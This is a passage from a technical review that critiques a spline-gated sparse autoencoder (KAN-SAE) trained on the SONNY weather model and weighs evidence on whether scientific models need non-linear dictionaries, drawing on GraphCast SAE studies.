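Adler, Loevenich and colleagues (2026) also combined KANs with SAEs, but differently from Cheon. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models using Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks*, they used KAN layers in place of a language model's usual feed-forward blocks, trained SAEs on the model's activations, and traced the latents back to the polynomials in the KAN layers. On TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, the model reached a loss of 2.89, nearly the same as a GPT-2 model with more parameters. They could also change the model's output by editing some of the polynomials.

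In that work, the curves are part of the network under study, so they describe how the network computes. Cheon leaves SONNY unchanged and puts the curves in the SAE, so they describe how KAN-SAE fits SONNY's activations. SONNY itself need not contain anything like these curves.

### One curve for each latent

KAN-SAE changes only the step of the standard SAE that turns the weighted inputs u = E(x − c) + b into coefficients:

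```
zⱼ = φⱼ(uⱼ)
```

Each latent j has its own cubic spline φⱼ with nine control points, which gives six intervals in the standard construction. The L1 penalty λ‖z‖₁ and the linear decoder x̂ = Dz + c stay the same.

SONNY's activations have 384 entries and Cheon used 1,024 latents, so E and D each contain 384 × 1,024 = 393,216 weights, or about 786,000 together. The splines add 9 × 1,024 = 9,216 control points, an increase of about 1.2%. A true KAN layer would need about 3.5 million control points, because it would have a separate curve on each of the 393,216 connections from the activation to the latents. Cheon acknowledges that KAN-SAE borrows only the splines from KANs. This adds few parameters, but it also means that plotting a latent's curve explains little by itself, because what the latent responds to depends mainly on its 384 ordinary weights in E.

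Cheon trained KAN-SAE on 3.6 million activations from SONNY's last full-width block, 7,200 for each of 500 days, making 100 passes through the data. λ rose from 0.00005 to 0.0001 during training. For comparison, Cheon trained a second SAE in the same way, but with ReLU in place of the splines. Each SAE took about four hours to train on a single GPU.

All the control points start at zero, so at first every latent outputs zero and the reconstruction is c, the average activation. E and b get no gradient because the curves are flat, and D gets none because all the coefficients are zero, so the first training step can change only the control points and c. The other weights start to change once the curves have some slope.

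### The reconstruction is still a sum

Writing out the decoder one latent at a time gives

```
x̂ = c + φ₁(u₁)d₁ + φ₂(u₂)d₂ + φ₃(u₃)d₃ + …
```

where d₁, d₂ and so on are the columns of D, and each u is a single weighted sum of the activation's entries plus a constant. However strange the curve φ₁ is, the first latent can only move the reconstruction back and forth along d₁. If its coefficient rises from 0 to 2, the reconstruction shifts by 2d₁, whatever the other coefficients are. No term contains z₁z₂ or depends on two latents in any other way. In PolySAE, by contrast, the size and direction of the shift can depend on which other latents are active.

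KAN-SAE therefore relaxes the gate but still mixes features additively, which conflicts with how Cheon presents it. Cheon defines the linear representation hypothesis as the claim that an activation is approximately a sum of scaled directions plus a constant, and says that ReLU enforces this assumption in the encoder. But the hypothesis doesn't restrict how the scaling factors depend on the activation. KAN-SAE's reconstruction is still a sum of scaled directions plus a constant, so the title *Beyond Linear Superposition* describes the gate at most.

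KAN-SAE can reproduce an activation in which features interact, even though its decoder is linear. Suppose the network adds the vector f₁f₂v when two features are both active, and the encoder can recover f₁ + f₂ and f₁ − f₂. One latent could apply ¼t² to the sum and another −¼t² to the difference, both with the dictionary vector v. By the identity for xy above, their contributions add up to f₁f₂v. The reconstruction is a sum over latents, but neither latent corresponds to a feature of the network. A ReLU SAE can approximate the same result with more latents. So good reconstruction by KAN-SAE doesn't establish that the network adds its features, and outperforming a ReLU SAE doesn't establish that the network mixes them non-linearly.

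### What a spline can do that a ReLU can't

A ReLU latent already has its own threshold and slope. Its weighted input u includes a constant b, which training sets separately for each latent, so a latent with b = −5 becomes active only when its weighted sum exceeds 5. Training can also make the latent's response steeper by lengthening its row of E. Cheon describes ReLU as a universal threshold that applies identically to all latents, which is true only in the sense that every latent becomes active when its u passes zero. The spline adds only the freedom for the response to bend after that point.

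This freedom can help in the earlier two-neuron example, where a ReLU with a threshold of 0.75 removed a false reading for "happy" but reduced a true value of 1 to 0.25. Making the response four times as steep restores the value of 1 but turns a true value of 2 into 5. A spline with knots close enough together could output 0 up to 0.75, then rise to 1 at an input of 1 and 2 at an input of 2. A JumpReLU with a threshold between 0.75 and 1 also removes the false reading and leaves values of 1 and 2 unchanged. All of these gates give the same output for a true value of 0.75 as for interference of that size.

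Saturation is harder for a ReLU SAE, but it can manage with two latents. Suppose a latent's contribution should grow with u and then stay at 1. For u ≥ 0,

```
min(u, 1) = ReLU(u) − ReLU(u − 1)
```

The two latents need the same row in E, constants in b that differ by 1, and the dictionary vectors d and −d. At u = 0.5 their coefficients are 0.5 and 0. At u = 3 they are 3 and 2, so together the latents contribute 1 along d. A spline can approximate the same curve with a single latent.

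The reconstructions are the same, but the ReLU pair has a larger sparsity penalty when u > 1. Its penalty is then (2u − 1)λ, while the spline latent's stays at λ. At u = 3, for example, the penalties are 5λ and λ. A ReLU SAE can therefore represent saturation, but training discourages it from doing so. The pair is also harder to interpret, because a researcher would have to notice that the second latent exists only to cancel part of the first.

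The same construction works for more complicated curves. *Relating Piecewise Linear Kolmogorov Arnold Networks to ReLU Networks* (Schoots, Villani and uit de Bos, 2025) shows how to turn a one-variable function made of n straight segments into a layer of n ReLUs. Over a bounded range of inputs, a large enough ReLU SAE can therefore approximate any KAN-SAE as closely as desired, but it would need many more latents. Each extra ReLU latent needs 384 weights in the encoder, 384 in the decoder and a constant, so the 9,216 control points use only about as many parameters as 12 extra latents. If many latents need curved gates, splines can provide them with far fewer parameters.

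Splines can also produce a bump, which is high for medium inputs and zero for small and large ones. This overcomes one of the limits that Hindupur and colleagues identified. With three concepts at distances of 0, 1 and 3 along a line, a spline latent can respond only to the middle one, which no ReLU latent can do. Three ReLU latents can imitate the bump:

```
ReLU(u) − 2·ReLU(u − 1) + ReLU(u − 2)
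```

This is 1 at u = 1 and 0 at u = 3. But at u = 3 all three latents are active, with coefficients of 3, 4 and 1 that cancel out. None of them responds only to the middle concept. A spline latent still depends on a single weighted sum, so its response is the same everywhere on any hyperplane perpendicular to its row of E. It can be active only between two such hyperplanes, but its activity can't be confined to a region bounded on all sides.

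It is less clear how often an SAE needs a saturating gate, because it reconstructs the model's activations rather than the weather. Suppose SONNY computes a value for blocking that levels off, and writes it along a direction d. A latent that reads along d then gets an input that has already levelled off, which a plain ReLU can reproduce. A saturating gate helps only if the latent's input keeps rising after its contribution should level off, for instance because another feature interferes with the reading. The thresholds and saturation that Cheon describes in the atmosphere are therefore a reason to try learned gates, but they don't establish that SONNY's activations require them.

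### Negative coefficients and missing zeros

The added flexibility makes a latent's coefficient harder to interpret. ReLU never outputs a negative number, so a coefficient in a standard SAE can stand for how much of a feature is present. A spline goes below zero wherever its control points are negative enough, and the latent then subtracts its dictionary vector from the reconstruction. This may be useful for a feature with two directions, such as unusually warm and unusually cold. But one latent could also represent two unrelated features with opposite directions, like the features stored as +1 and −1 in the earlier example. The L1 penalty doesn't discourage this, because it depends only on a coefficient's absolute value. If the spline rises and falls, two different inputs can also produce the same coefficient.

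The spline gate also has trouble producing exact zeros. ReLU outputs zero for every negative input, but a cubic spline is zero throughout an interval only if all four control points that affect the interval are exactly zero. These points start at zero, but training soon moves them. The penalty pushes coefficients towards zero, but the gate has no mechanism to keep them there, so a latent that seems to be off may have a coefficient of 0.01. JumpReLU and TopK avoid this because they set small coefficients to exactly zero.

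This affects what "sparse" means. In a standard SAE, a researcher can measure sparsity by counting the active latents for each input, but in KAN-SAE nearly all of them may be slightly active. A small sum of coefficients doesn't imply that few latents are in use either, since ten latents at 10 and a thousand at 0.1 both add up to 100. Cheon therefore judges whether a latent is alive by the size of its largest control point rather than by whether it ever activates.

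A dead ReLU latent gets no gradient because its inputs fall in the ReLU's flat region. A spline usually has some slope there, so training can still change the latent's weights. Cheon credits this for KAN-SAE's lower share of dead latents.

### Inputs beyond the last knot

A ReLU keeps rising as its input grows, but a spline covers only a limited range. Cheon spaced the knots evenly between the 1st and 99th percentiles of the weighted inputs in a sample of 50,000 activations. For each latent, about 2% of the inputs in that sample therefore lie outside the range, which would be 144 of the 7,200 patches on an average weather map. This share can grow during training because changes to E and b change the inputs. Liu and colleagues deal with this by moving the knots as their networks train, but Cheon doesn't describe doing this.

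Cheon doesn't give enough detail to determine what KAN-SAE does with these inputs. Taken literally, its formula makes the coefficient fall to zero far enough outside the range, because every bump ends. Liu and colleagues' KANs don't have this problem because each of their curves also includes a SiLU, a smooth relative of ReLU that continues beyond the knots, but KAN-SAE's formula has no such term. Other designs, including those in *KANLab* (2026), which presents a visual tool for exploring KANs, and *GS-KAN* (2025), cut off the input at the edge of the range. *GS-KAN* notes that the gradient is then zero for inputs outside the range.

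For a weather model, the rare inputs at the edges could well be the most interesting. If KAN-SAE follows its formula literally, a heatwave latent could switch off during the most extreme heatwaves. If it clips inputs at the edges, the latent would give the same coefficient for a severe heatwave and a record-breaking one. A plot of the coefficient against temperature would then show saturation caused by where Cheon put the last knot.

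## What the KAN-SAE experiments show

Cheon reports that KAN-SAE has far fewer dead latents than a ReLU SAE trained on the same activations, and that it finds a latent for European heatwaves that the ReLU SAE misses. Cheon concludes that non-linear gates are essential for interpreting weather models, but the experiments support a much weaker claim. Learned gates probably keep more latents alive, but the heatwave result comes from one event and apparently one training run of each SAE. An ordinary SAE with a better gate than ReLU might also have done as well.

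### The weather model and its data

SONNY (Cheon, 2026) is a transformer with 20.5 million parameters, which is small for a global weather model. It trains in about five and a half days on a single GPU, while GraphCast, which works at a finer resolution, took four weeks on 32 chips. SONNY uses a global grid with points 1.5° apart and predicts how the weather will change over the next 6, 12 or 24 hours. Its early layers process only winds, pressure and the height of pressure surfaces. Its later, "full-width" layers add temperature and humidity, and a final layer turns the result back into a weather map.

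The training data come from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather known as a reanalysis. Weather stations, balloons and satellites leave gaps, so a reanalysis combines historical observations with a physics-based weather model to estimate the state of the whole atmosphere at regular intervals. *Searth Transformer* (2026) describes ERA5 as the fifth-generation reanalysis of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, with a native grid of 0.25°. SONNY uses a version with a coarser grid.

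Cheon took the SAEs' 3.6 million training activations from layer 5, the last full-width block, using 500 days from 2016 and 2017. Each map has 7,200 patches, which is consistent with patches of two by two grid points, so each is probably about 3° across. Cheon reports 51 test days from 2018 to 2022 in the text but 53 in one figure.

*Sonny* gives SONNY's training period as 1979–2018, while the KAN-SAE paper gives it as 1979–2015. If the longer period is right, SONNY's training data included the typhoon discussed below and the days used for the SAEs, but not the heatwave.

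### The main results

The only baseline is the otherwise identical ReLU SAE, which also has 1,024 latents.

| | KAN-SAE | ReLU SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Live latents | 975 | 566 |
| Dead latents | 4.8% | 44.5% |
| Explained variance | 84.2% | 86.6% |
| Mean L1 norm (sum of absolute coefficients) | 111.4 | 147.4 |
| Median absolute correlation between latents | 0.076 | 0.092 |
| Pairs with an absolute correlation above 0.3 | 4.4% | 11.9% |

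The ReLU SAE reconstructs the activations better than KAN-SAE, although it has 409 fewer live latents. It leaves 13.4% of the variance unexplained, compared with 15.8% for KAN-SAE, so KAN-SAE's squared error is about 18% larger. If reconstructing SONNY's activations required curved gates, we would expect KAN-SAE to have the lower error.

KAN-SAE has smaller coefficients but a larger error, so neither SAE is better on both measures. Using the same λ for both doesn't make the comparison fair, because two gates can respond differently to the same penalty. The usual solution is to train each kind of SAE with several values of λ and plot the error against the sparsity. Cheon gives only one point for each. With a larger λ, the ReLU SAE would have smaller coefficients and a larger error, and nobody knows whether it would then be better or worse than KAN-SAE.

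If the loss is exactly as written in the paper, KAN-SAE probably ended with a higher loss than the ReLU SAE. At the final λ of 0.0001, its smaller coefficients lower the penalty by 0.0036. Its extra error adds 2.4% of the activations' average squared distance from their mean, which is more than 0.0036 unless that average is below 0.15. An average that small would be surprising when the coefficients add up to more than 100. Since a spline can closely approximate a ReLU, KAN-SAE could have come close to the ReLU SAE's loss, so a higher loss would suggest that splines are harder to train.

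The correlations are evidence that KAN-SAE's latents duplicate each other less, but only over Europe. Cheon averaged each latent over a European region on each of 500 days and correlated the resulting time series. A latent active in Spain and another active in Finland can look redundant on this measure if both follow the seasons, and the measure may miss latents that duplicate each other over the Pacific. The median correlation fell by 17%, slightly less than the 20% stated in the abstract. The share of strongly correlated pairs fell more, from 11.9% to 4.4%.

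### What counts as a live latent

The most prominent result, 975 live latents against 566, depends on two definitions of "live". A ReLU latent is live if it is ever active. A KAN-SAE latent is live if its largest control point is at least 1.4021 in absolute value. Cheon chose this threshold because it falls between two clusters of control point sizes.

A large control point shows that a latent's curve is far from zero somewhere, but few inputs may reach that part of the curve. The ReLU definition would not work for KAN-SAE either, because its coefficients are rarely exactly zero. Both SAEs have dictionary vectors of length one, so their coefficients are on the same scale, and one could compare them by counting the latents in each whose coefficient exceeds the same cutoff on the test data. The gap between the two SAEs is wide enough that some of it would probably remain.

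Cheon also reports that the median latent was active on 51 of the 53 test days in KAN-SAE but on only one in the ReLU SAE. If these medians cover all 1,024 latents, the ReLU SAE's low median mostly reflects its dead latents. Since 44.5% of its latents were never active, the median falls just above them and is a poor measure of how often the 566 working latents are active.

It is also unclear which SAE is sparser. Cheon argues that KAN-SAE represents the same information with fewer active latents, but bases this on the L1 norm, which can be small even if many latents are slightly active. The paper doesn't report how many latents are active per patch for either SAE.

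### A stronger baseline

A ReLU SAE in which 44.5% of the latents are dead is a weak baseline, because there are several standard remedies, including TopK and gated encoders, which Cheon mentions but does not test. *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model* had also reported trouble with dead latents in L1-penalised SAEs on GraphCast, and more success with TopK and an auxiliary loss that trains dead latents to reconstruct what the live ones fail to reconstruct. *Mind the Tail* (2026), a study of a vision model, uses the same loss and compares ReLU with two kinds of TopK gate. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) combines TopK with periodic resets of dead latents.

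A comparison of this kind exists for language models. Yin, Townsend and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Sparse Autoencoder*, took published SAEs and replaced their gates with a learned curve, a ratio of two polynomials with negative outputs set to zero. Unlike in KAN-SAE, all the latents share one curve. The researchers then trained each SAE further while keeping the average number of active latents almost constant. As a control, they repeated the extra training with the gate frozen in its initial shape. For Pythia-160m, a small language model, the mean squared errors (times 100) were:

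| Original gate | Published SAE | Extra training, frozen gate | Extra training, learned gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 2.60 | 2.54 | 1.69 |
| JumpReLU | 1.34 | 1.33 | 1.31 |
| TopK | 1.30 | 1.29 | 1.24 |

The learned gate reduced the error by 35% when it replaced ReLU, but by only 2% when it replaced JumpReLU and 5% when it replaced TopK. The curve that started as a ReLU also developed a steep jump near zero, much like the one built into JumpReLU. So standard gates seem to provide most of what a learned gate adds to a ReLU SAE.

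The same experiment supports Cheon's explanation for the dead latents. In the SAE that started with a ReLU, the share of live latents rose from 76.2% to 99.9% with the learned gate, but only to 79.7% with the frozen one. However, the published TopK SAE already had 99.5%, and a learned gate lowered the share from 100% to 92% in an SAE for GPT-2 small. These experiments used language models and a shared curve, so the results may not carry over to SONNY, but they suggest that a TopK or JumpReLU SAE would have been a much harder baseline to beat.

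### The heatwave and typhoon latents

To find interpretable latents without weather labels, Cheon ranked the live ones by how geographically concentrated their average activity was. Latent 590 is most active over western Europe, and was most active on 27 June 2019, at the height of a record-breaking heatwave. Its map overlaps with that day's blocking anticyclone and peaks 2° from the centre of the event. The best match in the ReLU SAE peaks 51° away, over the Middle East.

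Latent 831 is most active over the western North Pacific and peaks on 14 September 2018, during Typhoon Mangkhut. For this storm, the best latents of both SAEs peak within 3° of the centre, about the width of one patch. Cheon finds that KAN-SAE's maps are more concentrated across the typhoon days, but accepts that an ordinary SAE can detect typhoons. So of the two case studies, only the heatwave involves a feature that the baseline missed.

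A small distance is weaker evidence when there are many latents to choose from. If 975 latents peaked at random points on the globe, the one nearest to any given event would typically be about 3° away. With 566 latents, the distance would be about 4°. The timing of latent 590 is better evidence, because the latent peaks on the right day as well as in the right place.

The 51° distance is harder to interpret because at least one of 566 randomly placed peaks would almost certainly be closer. Either the ReLU SAE's latents tend not to peak near Europe, or Cheon chose the best match by a criterion other than distance. The paper refers to a "best-m-in-n" strategy for the case studies without defining it.

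It is also uncertain whether latent 590 represents heatwaves. A latent for hot weather in western Europe, or for summer high pressure there, could peak on 27 June 2019 too. Distinguishing these would require knowing how often the latent is active without a heatwave and how often it is inactive during one. Cheon shows that, on the heatwave days, latent 590 usually peaks closer to the event than the matching ReLU SAE latent does, but does not report either rate.

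The ReLU SAE may lack a heatwave latent only because of its random seed. In *Tropical Cyclone Attributes in Sparse Autoencoder Features of an AI Weather Model*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained five TopK SAEs on the same layer of GraphCast, changing only the seed. Scores for how well each SAE's best latent matched the position of cyclones ranged from 0.345 to 0.512, where 1 is perfect. With that much variation between seeds, a heatwave latent missing from one run could well appear in the next.

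### Could a ReLU follow the heatwave latent's curve?

Latent 590's curve stays near zero for ordinary weather and rises sharply when a blocking anticyclone is present. Cheon argues that the ReLU SAE missed the heatwave because a ReLU can't express such a threshold.

But a ReLU also stays at zero and then rises, and training already sets the threshold and slope separately for each ReLU latent. However, a single ReLU can't keep getting steeper after the threshold.

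A few ReLUs can do that as well. Of KAN-SAE's 975 live curves, Cheon classifies 902 as convex, meaning that they bend upwards, and only 73 as concave. Convex curves are the easy case for a ReLU SAE. Take a curve that is zero up to 5, rises with slope 1 until 7 and then with slope 3:

```
φ(u) = ReLU(u − 5) + 2·ReLU(u − 7)
```

Two ReLU latents with the same dictionary vector reproduce the spline latent's curve. At u = 8 their coefficients are 3 and 2, and the single spline latent's coefficient is 5, so the sparsity penalty is 5λ either way. This works for any curve that starts at zero, rises and never becomes less steep, because no ReLU has to cancel another. In the earlier saturation example, the second ReLU latent had to cancel part of the first, which raised the penalty. So the splines mostly learned shapes that a ReLU SAE can approximate without a larger penalty.

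A single spline latent is still a simpler description than two ReLU latents that share a direction. Two such ReLU latents would be strongly correlated, and pairs like this might explain some of the redundancy that Cheon measured in the ReLU SAE, but the paper doesn't examine this.

Cheon also measures how far each curve departs from a straight line and reports a median score of 0.43. This doesn't show that the curves differ from a ReLU, since a ReLU isn't a straight line either. If the inputs are spread evenly on both sides of a ReLU's corner, the best straight line explains only 80% of the variance in its output. A better test would replace each spline with its best-fitting ReLU or JumpReLU and measure how much worse the reconstruction gets.

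### Steering the forecast

Cheon tested whether latent 590 affects SONNY's forecasts by adding a multiple of its dictionary vector to the layer-5 activations:

```
new activation = x + αd
```

The test varied the strength α from 0 to 2 for each day from 25 to 29 June 2019. At α = 2, the 24-hour forecast for Europe warmed by 1.42 K on average, and by more than 3 K in parts of France and the Iberian Peninsula. Pressure surfaces in the middle of the atmosphere rose and surface pressure fell, as one might expect with a hot anticyclone. The warming was almost exactly proportional to α, with r² above 0.99 on each day.

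Cheon interprets the straight line as a sign that latent 590 encodes a continuous scale of heatwave intensity that doesn't saturate. The line is evidence that the direction d influences the forecast temperature, but it isn't evidence about the spline φ, because the spline is part of the SAE's encoder, which this experiment skips. Cheon picked α by hand and added a fixed vector, as one would when steering with a latent from a ReLU SAE. With the same d, the response would be identical for any shape of φ.

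The response measures how a push in one direction affects the rest of SONNY, and very little of SONNY comes after layer 5. *Sonny* reports that only the final layer and the step that reassembles the patches follow the last full-width block. In transformers of this type, the final layer is usually a normalisation followed by a matrix multiplication. If that is true of SONNY, the response to a modest push in almost any direction would be nearly linear, at least for a forecast made in one 24-hour step. The result would then be expected from ordinary additive features and would not be evidence of a threshold.

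The location of the warming is puzzling for the same reason. The formula adds the same vector to every activation, yet Cheon reports almost no effect outside western Europe. A final layer that processes each patch separately should change patches all over the world by similar amounts. Cheon may have added the vector only over Europe, which would guarantee a local effect, or SONNY may have further layers after layer 5 that the paper doesn't describe.

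The paper reports no comparison with a random vector of the same length, another KAN-SAE latent or a latent from the ReLU SAE. A random vector would show how much warming to expect from any push of that size, and how linear the response would be. A ReLU latent would show whether KAN-SAE's directions are better for steering, which is what matters when choosing a gate. Cheon also doesn't give latent 590's usual coefficient during a heatwave, so it is unclear whether α = 2 is a small change or one far outside the normal range. The GraphCast researchers avoided this problem by scaling their cyclone latent's own coefficient up or down.

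The experiment steered only heatwave days and never used a negative α. It therefore doesn't show whether the vector could produce a heatwave in ordinary weather or remove an existing one, although Cheon lists effects of "up to ±3 K" among the contributions.

Cheon says in the abstract that steering confirmed the typhoon latent, but reports steering results only for latent 590, not for latent 831. Liu and colleagues seem to read the paper the same way, because they cite both it and the GraphCast paper for latents that track cyclones, but only the GraphCast paper for an intervention on one.

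### The proposed circuit

Cheon also tried to explain what activates latent 590, the heatwave latent. Two of the KAN-SAE latents for layer 0 correlated especially strongly with it over the 500 training days. Latent 372, which is active across much of Eurasia, had a correlation of 0.90, and latent 2, which is active around the globe, had one of −0.897. Cheon describes them as a push–pull circuit, in which a heatwave strengthens latent 372 and weakens latent 2, and the two changes together activate latent 590.

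A correlation of 0.90 doesn't show that one latent drives another, because both could be following the seasons. The 500 days span two years, and any latent that follows temperature in the northern hemisphere will rise in summer and fall in winter. Latent 372 is stronger on hot European days and latent 2 on cold ones, as they would be if both followed the seasons. Their correlations with the same third latent are 0.90 and −0.897, so their correlation with each other must be −0.61 or lower. The "push" and the "pull" may therefore be largely one signal with opposite signs.

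The correlations also fit badly with the description of latent 590 as a threshold detector. If the latent were near zero except during blocking, its time series would consist of occasional spikes, and a broad pattern over Eurasia would be unlikely to correlate with it at 0.90. The high correlation suggests that latent 590 tracks something smoother, such as the season or the temperature in general.

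Cheon does not report whether the latents still correlate after the average seasonal cycle is removed, which would be easy to check. Cheon also reports no causal test, which would involve suppressing latent 372 or latent 2 in layer 0, running the intervening layers and measuring whether latent 590 changes as expected under the circuit.

### Acknowledged limits and later work

Cheon acknowledges that the analysis covers one layer of one model and two weather phenomena, each in a single region. The circuit also uses layer 0, but the comparison with the ReLU SAE doesn't. Cheon also concedes that the cutoff for live latents has no principled basis and that a better criterion would make the results easier to reproduce.

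No replication, revision or published reply seems to have appeared since May 2026. In October, Liu and colleagues still cited the first version of the paper, and they used ordinary TopK SAEs in their own work on GraphCast without trying splines. They also warn that a match between a latent and a cyclone doesn't show that the model uses the latent in its forecasts. The same is true of SONNY's typhoon latent. *Sonny-ENS* (2026) presents a later version of SONNY that produces sets of forecasts, and states that its code and trained weights will be released on publication. Other researchers could then at least compare spline, TopK and JumpReLU gates on a closely related model.

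## Do models of physical and scientific data need non-linear dictionaries?

Cheon argues that thresholds and saturation in the weather justify learned gates in the dictionary. This inference is weak because a model can forecast a very non-linear system and still store what it has computed as a sum of scaled directions in its activations. Ordinary SAEs and single steering directions have recovered a good deal of recognisable physics from scientific models. They have also missed some things, including atmospheric blocking, but none of these failures so far is clear evidence of non-linear mixing.

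### From non-linear physics to non-linear mixing

The argument for non-linear dictionaries rests on the fact that physical data contain relations that are not weighted sums. Water freezes at a threshold temperature, and air can hold only so much vapour before some of it condenses. A fluid can flow smoothly or break up into eddies, and the change between the two is fairly abrupt. Variables are also coupled. The moisture that wind carries is humidity times wind speed, so the effect of more wind depends on how humid the air is. A good forecasting model has to capture these relations somehow.

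But physics describes how quantities determine one another and change over time, whereas additive mixing concerns how one layer stores the quantities it already has. The network's non-linear layers can compute new quantities from the stored ones. Suppose one layer holds a humidity of 2 and a wind speed of 3. The next layer can multiply them to get the moisture transport, 6, and write it along a new direction w, contributing 6w. If humidity and wind speed both double, the transport is 24 and the contribution is 24w. The contribution is non-linear in humidity and wind speed but proportional to the transport, so an ordinary dictionary with a latent for transport can reproduce it. As with "happy cat", the contribution is an interaction only if transport isn't on the list of features.

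A better argument for non-linear dictionaries is that a model has limited room for separate directions. If every useful product or threshold gets its own direction, many directions overlap, which works well only if the features are sparse. A feature for dogs is sparse because most texts aren't about dogs, but every patch of atmosphere has a temperature, a pressure and a wind. This is a good reason to doubt that scientific models have sparse features, but a weaker reason to doubt that their features add linearly. Neither a spline gate nor a product term would make a feature sparse if it is always present.

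Some evidence suggests that superposition matters less in certain scientific models. Shi and colleagues report an experiment by Yıldırım on PatchTST, a transformer that forecasts time series. Much of the SAE's dictionary stayed inactive, widening it changed performance by only 0.214% on average, and interventions on the dominant latents barely changed the forecast. Yıldırım concluded that this model doesn't need superposition to forecast well, though the experiment covered only one location in one model.

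### A system that becomes linear with one more coordinate

A small example shows why non-linear dynamics don't require a non-linear representation. Brunton, Brunton and colleagues (2015), in *Koopman invariant subspaces and finite linear representations of nonlinear dynamical systems*, study two variables that change as follows, where a prime means the rate of change:

```
x′ = μx
y′ = λ(y − x²)
```

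With μ = −0.05 and λ = −1, x decays slowly towards zero while y moves quickly towards x². The system is non-linear. If y starts at 0, doubling the starting value of x quadruples every later value of y.

Now add a third coordinate, z = x². Its rate of change is 2x times the rate of change of x, which is 2μx², or 2μz. The system becomes

```
x′ = μx
y′ = λy − λz
z′ = 2μz
```

Every right-hand side is now a weighted sum, and the equations are still exact. But only points with z = x² represent states of the original system, and they form a curved surface. Doubling the point (1, 0, 1) gives (2, 0, 2), which is not on that surface.

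The same step works when a variable depends on the product of two others. If x₁ and x₂ change at constant relative rates μ₁ and μ₂, and y moves towards x₁x₂, then the product x₁x₂ changes at the relative rate μ₁ + μ₂ and can serve as the extra coordinate.

A layer that stored the first system as xw₁ + yw₂ + x²w₃ would mix features additively, so a linear dictionary would be enough. Non-linear physics therefore doesn't imply non-linear mixing. But the example doesn't test superposition, because three coordinates fit into three dimensions at right angles, without interference. It also doesn't show that training would find the extra coordinate, x². And calling the system linear in these coordinates describes how they change over time, not how a layer combines features or how a readout recovers them.

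The method doesn't work for every system either. Brunton and colleagues point out that a finite linear system can't have several isolated resting points. So if a system has several, no finite set of coordinates that includes the original variables can make it linear. One example is x′ = x − x³, a very simple version of two weather regimes, which settles at 1 or −1 depending on which side of zero it starts. Adding x³ as a coordinate makes the equation for x linear, but the rate of change of x³ is 3x³ − 3x⁵, so x⁵ has to be added too, then x⁷, and so on.

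A forecasting network can avoid this problem because it doesn't need linear dynamics. Over a short time step h, x moves to about x + h(x − x³), which is a weighted sum of x and x³. If a layer represents both, an ordinary matrix can compute the step, and the network's non-linear parts can then compute the new cube. In *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model*, MacMillan and Ouellette apply SAEs to GraphCast and make a related comparison with SINDy, a method that writes a system's rate of change as a sparse sum of simple functions such as x² and cos x. These functions are non-linear, but the formula is a weighted sum of them. SINDy's users choose the functions in advance, whereas an SAE has to learn its directions from activations.

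### What an ordinary dictionary found in GraphCast

GraphCast takes two states of the atmosphere, six hours apart, and predicts the next one. It covers the globe with a mesh of 40,962 nodes. In each of its 16 layers, every node has an activation with 512 entries. Each layer computes an update with small non-linear networks and adds it to the activation. MacMillan and Ouellette ran GraphCast on weather data for every six hours from 1979 to 2019, collecting 2.39 billion activations per layer. They trained TopK SAEs of several sizes on layer 8. The one they examined most closely has a linear decoder and 4,096 latents, of which 32 are active at each node.

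Many latents follow a daily or yearly cycle. One is active over deserts in the early morning and another over oceans at a similar hour, while others mark the tropical rain belt or the rain forests. But an SAE trained on a GraphCast with random weights also had latents with daily and yearly cycles, so these cycles show only that the weather data vary by time of day and season. The most active latents of the random network mostly marked fixed regions of the globe, whereas those of the trained network looked more like weather patterns.

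Two seasonal latents track the extent of Arctic and Antarctic sea ice, although sea ice is neither an input nor an output of GraphCast. MacMillan and Ouellette suggest that the model infers where the ice is, but acknowledge that they show only a correlation. A latent for very cold polar air might produce a similar map. If the latents do represent ice, an additive dictionary can represent a quantity with a sharp threshold, such as frozen or not frozen.

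For a more objective test, MacMillan and Ouellette used a dataset in which people had marked tropical cyclones, atmospheric rivers (long, narrow bands of moist air) and blocking. They checked how well each latent's coefficient predicted each label at each node. Only about one node in 10,000 lies inside a cyclone, but the best cyclone latent reached an F1 of 0.48, roughly the score for finding half of the cyclone nodes when half of the flagged nodes are correct. The best single neuron scored 0.01. SAEs with 2,048 or 4,096 latents did best, and they suspect that larger ones split cyclones into regional types.

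The SAE's advantage was smaller for atmospheric rivers because one neuron already scored 0.30, but all but one of the SAEs still beat that neuron. One river latent was strongly active where moisture transport was high and did not simply follow the amount of moisture in the air. A linear dictionary can therefore have a latent that tracks a product of humidity and wind, as in the example above.

Blocking is the most interesting failure because Cheon uses it to motivate KAN-SAE. The best F1 for any latent in any of the SAEs was 0.1. A poor gate could be the cause, but there are simpler explanations. Blocking lasts for days, while GraphCast's input covers only two moments six hours apart. Blocking can also cover thousands of kilometres, and the test used one latent at one node. GraphCast may represent blocking in another layer, across many latents, or not at all. Cheon did not score KAN-SAE's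 heatwave latent against blocking labels, so we don't know whether a learned gate does better.

Some latents have little to do with weather and are active at particular points of GraphCast's mesh, probably because only some nodes have long-range connections. The dictionary may still be right to include these latents, because the model may well treat such nodes differently. Even a perfect dictionary for GraphCast would therefore contain some features that don't represent physics.

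### Making a hurricane stronger

MacMillan and Ouellette then tested whether the cyclone latent affects the forecast. They started a GraphCast forecast from 28 August 2021, as Hurricane Ida began to strengthen rapidly, and ran it for 40 steps, or ten days. At each step they multiplied the latent's coefficient by a fixed factor between 0.5 and 1.5, left all other latents unchanged and added back the SAE's reconstruction error.

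Larger factors gave stronger winds and lower pressure at the centre, and smaller ones gave a weaker storm. With a factor of 1.5, the hurricane grew out of control in an unphysical way. With the other factors (0.5, 0.9, 0.95, 1.05 and 1.1), the storm kept roughly its original path and died out over land as it should. Other cyclones responded similarly.

The researchers also checked whether the altered storms obeyed the laws of physics. Around the eye of a hurricane, the wind and the slope of the surrounding pressure surfaces should approximately satisfy

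```
g × slope = v²/r + fv
```

where g is the strength of gravity, v is the wind speed around the eye, r is the distance from it and f measures the effect of the Earth's rotation. Near the eye of a strong hurricane the squared term dominates, so a wind that is 10% stronger needs a slope about 20% steeper. MacMillan and Ouellette calculated the wind from the slope and compared it with the forecast wind. The two agreed well for moderate changes to the latent.

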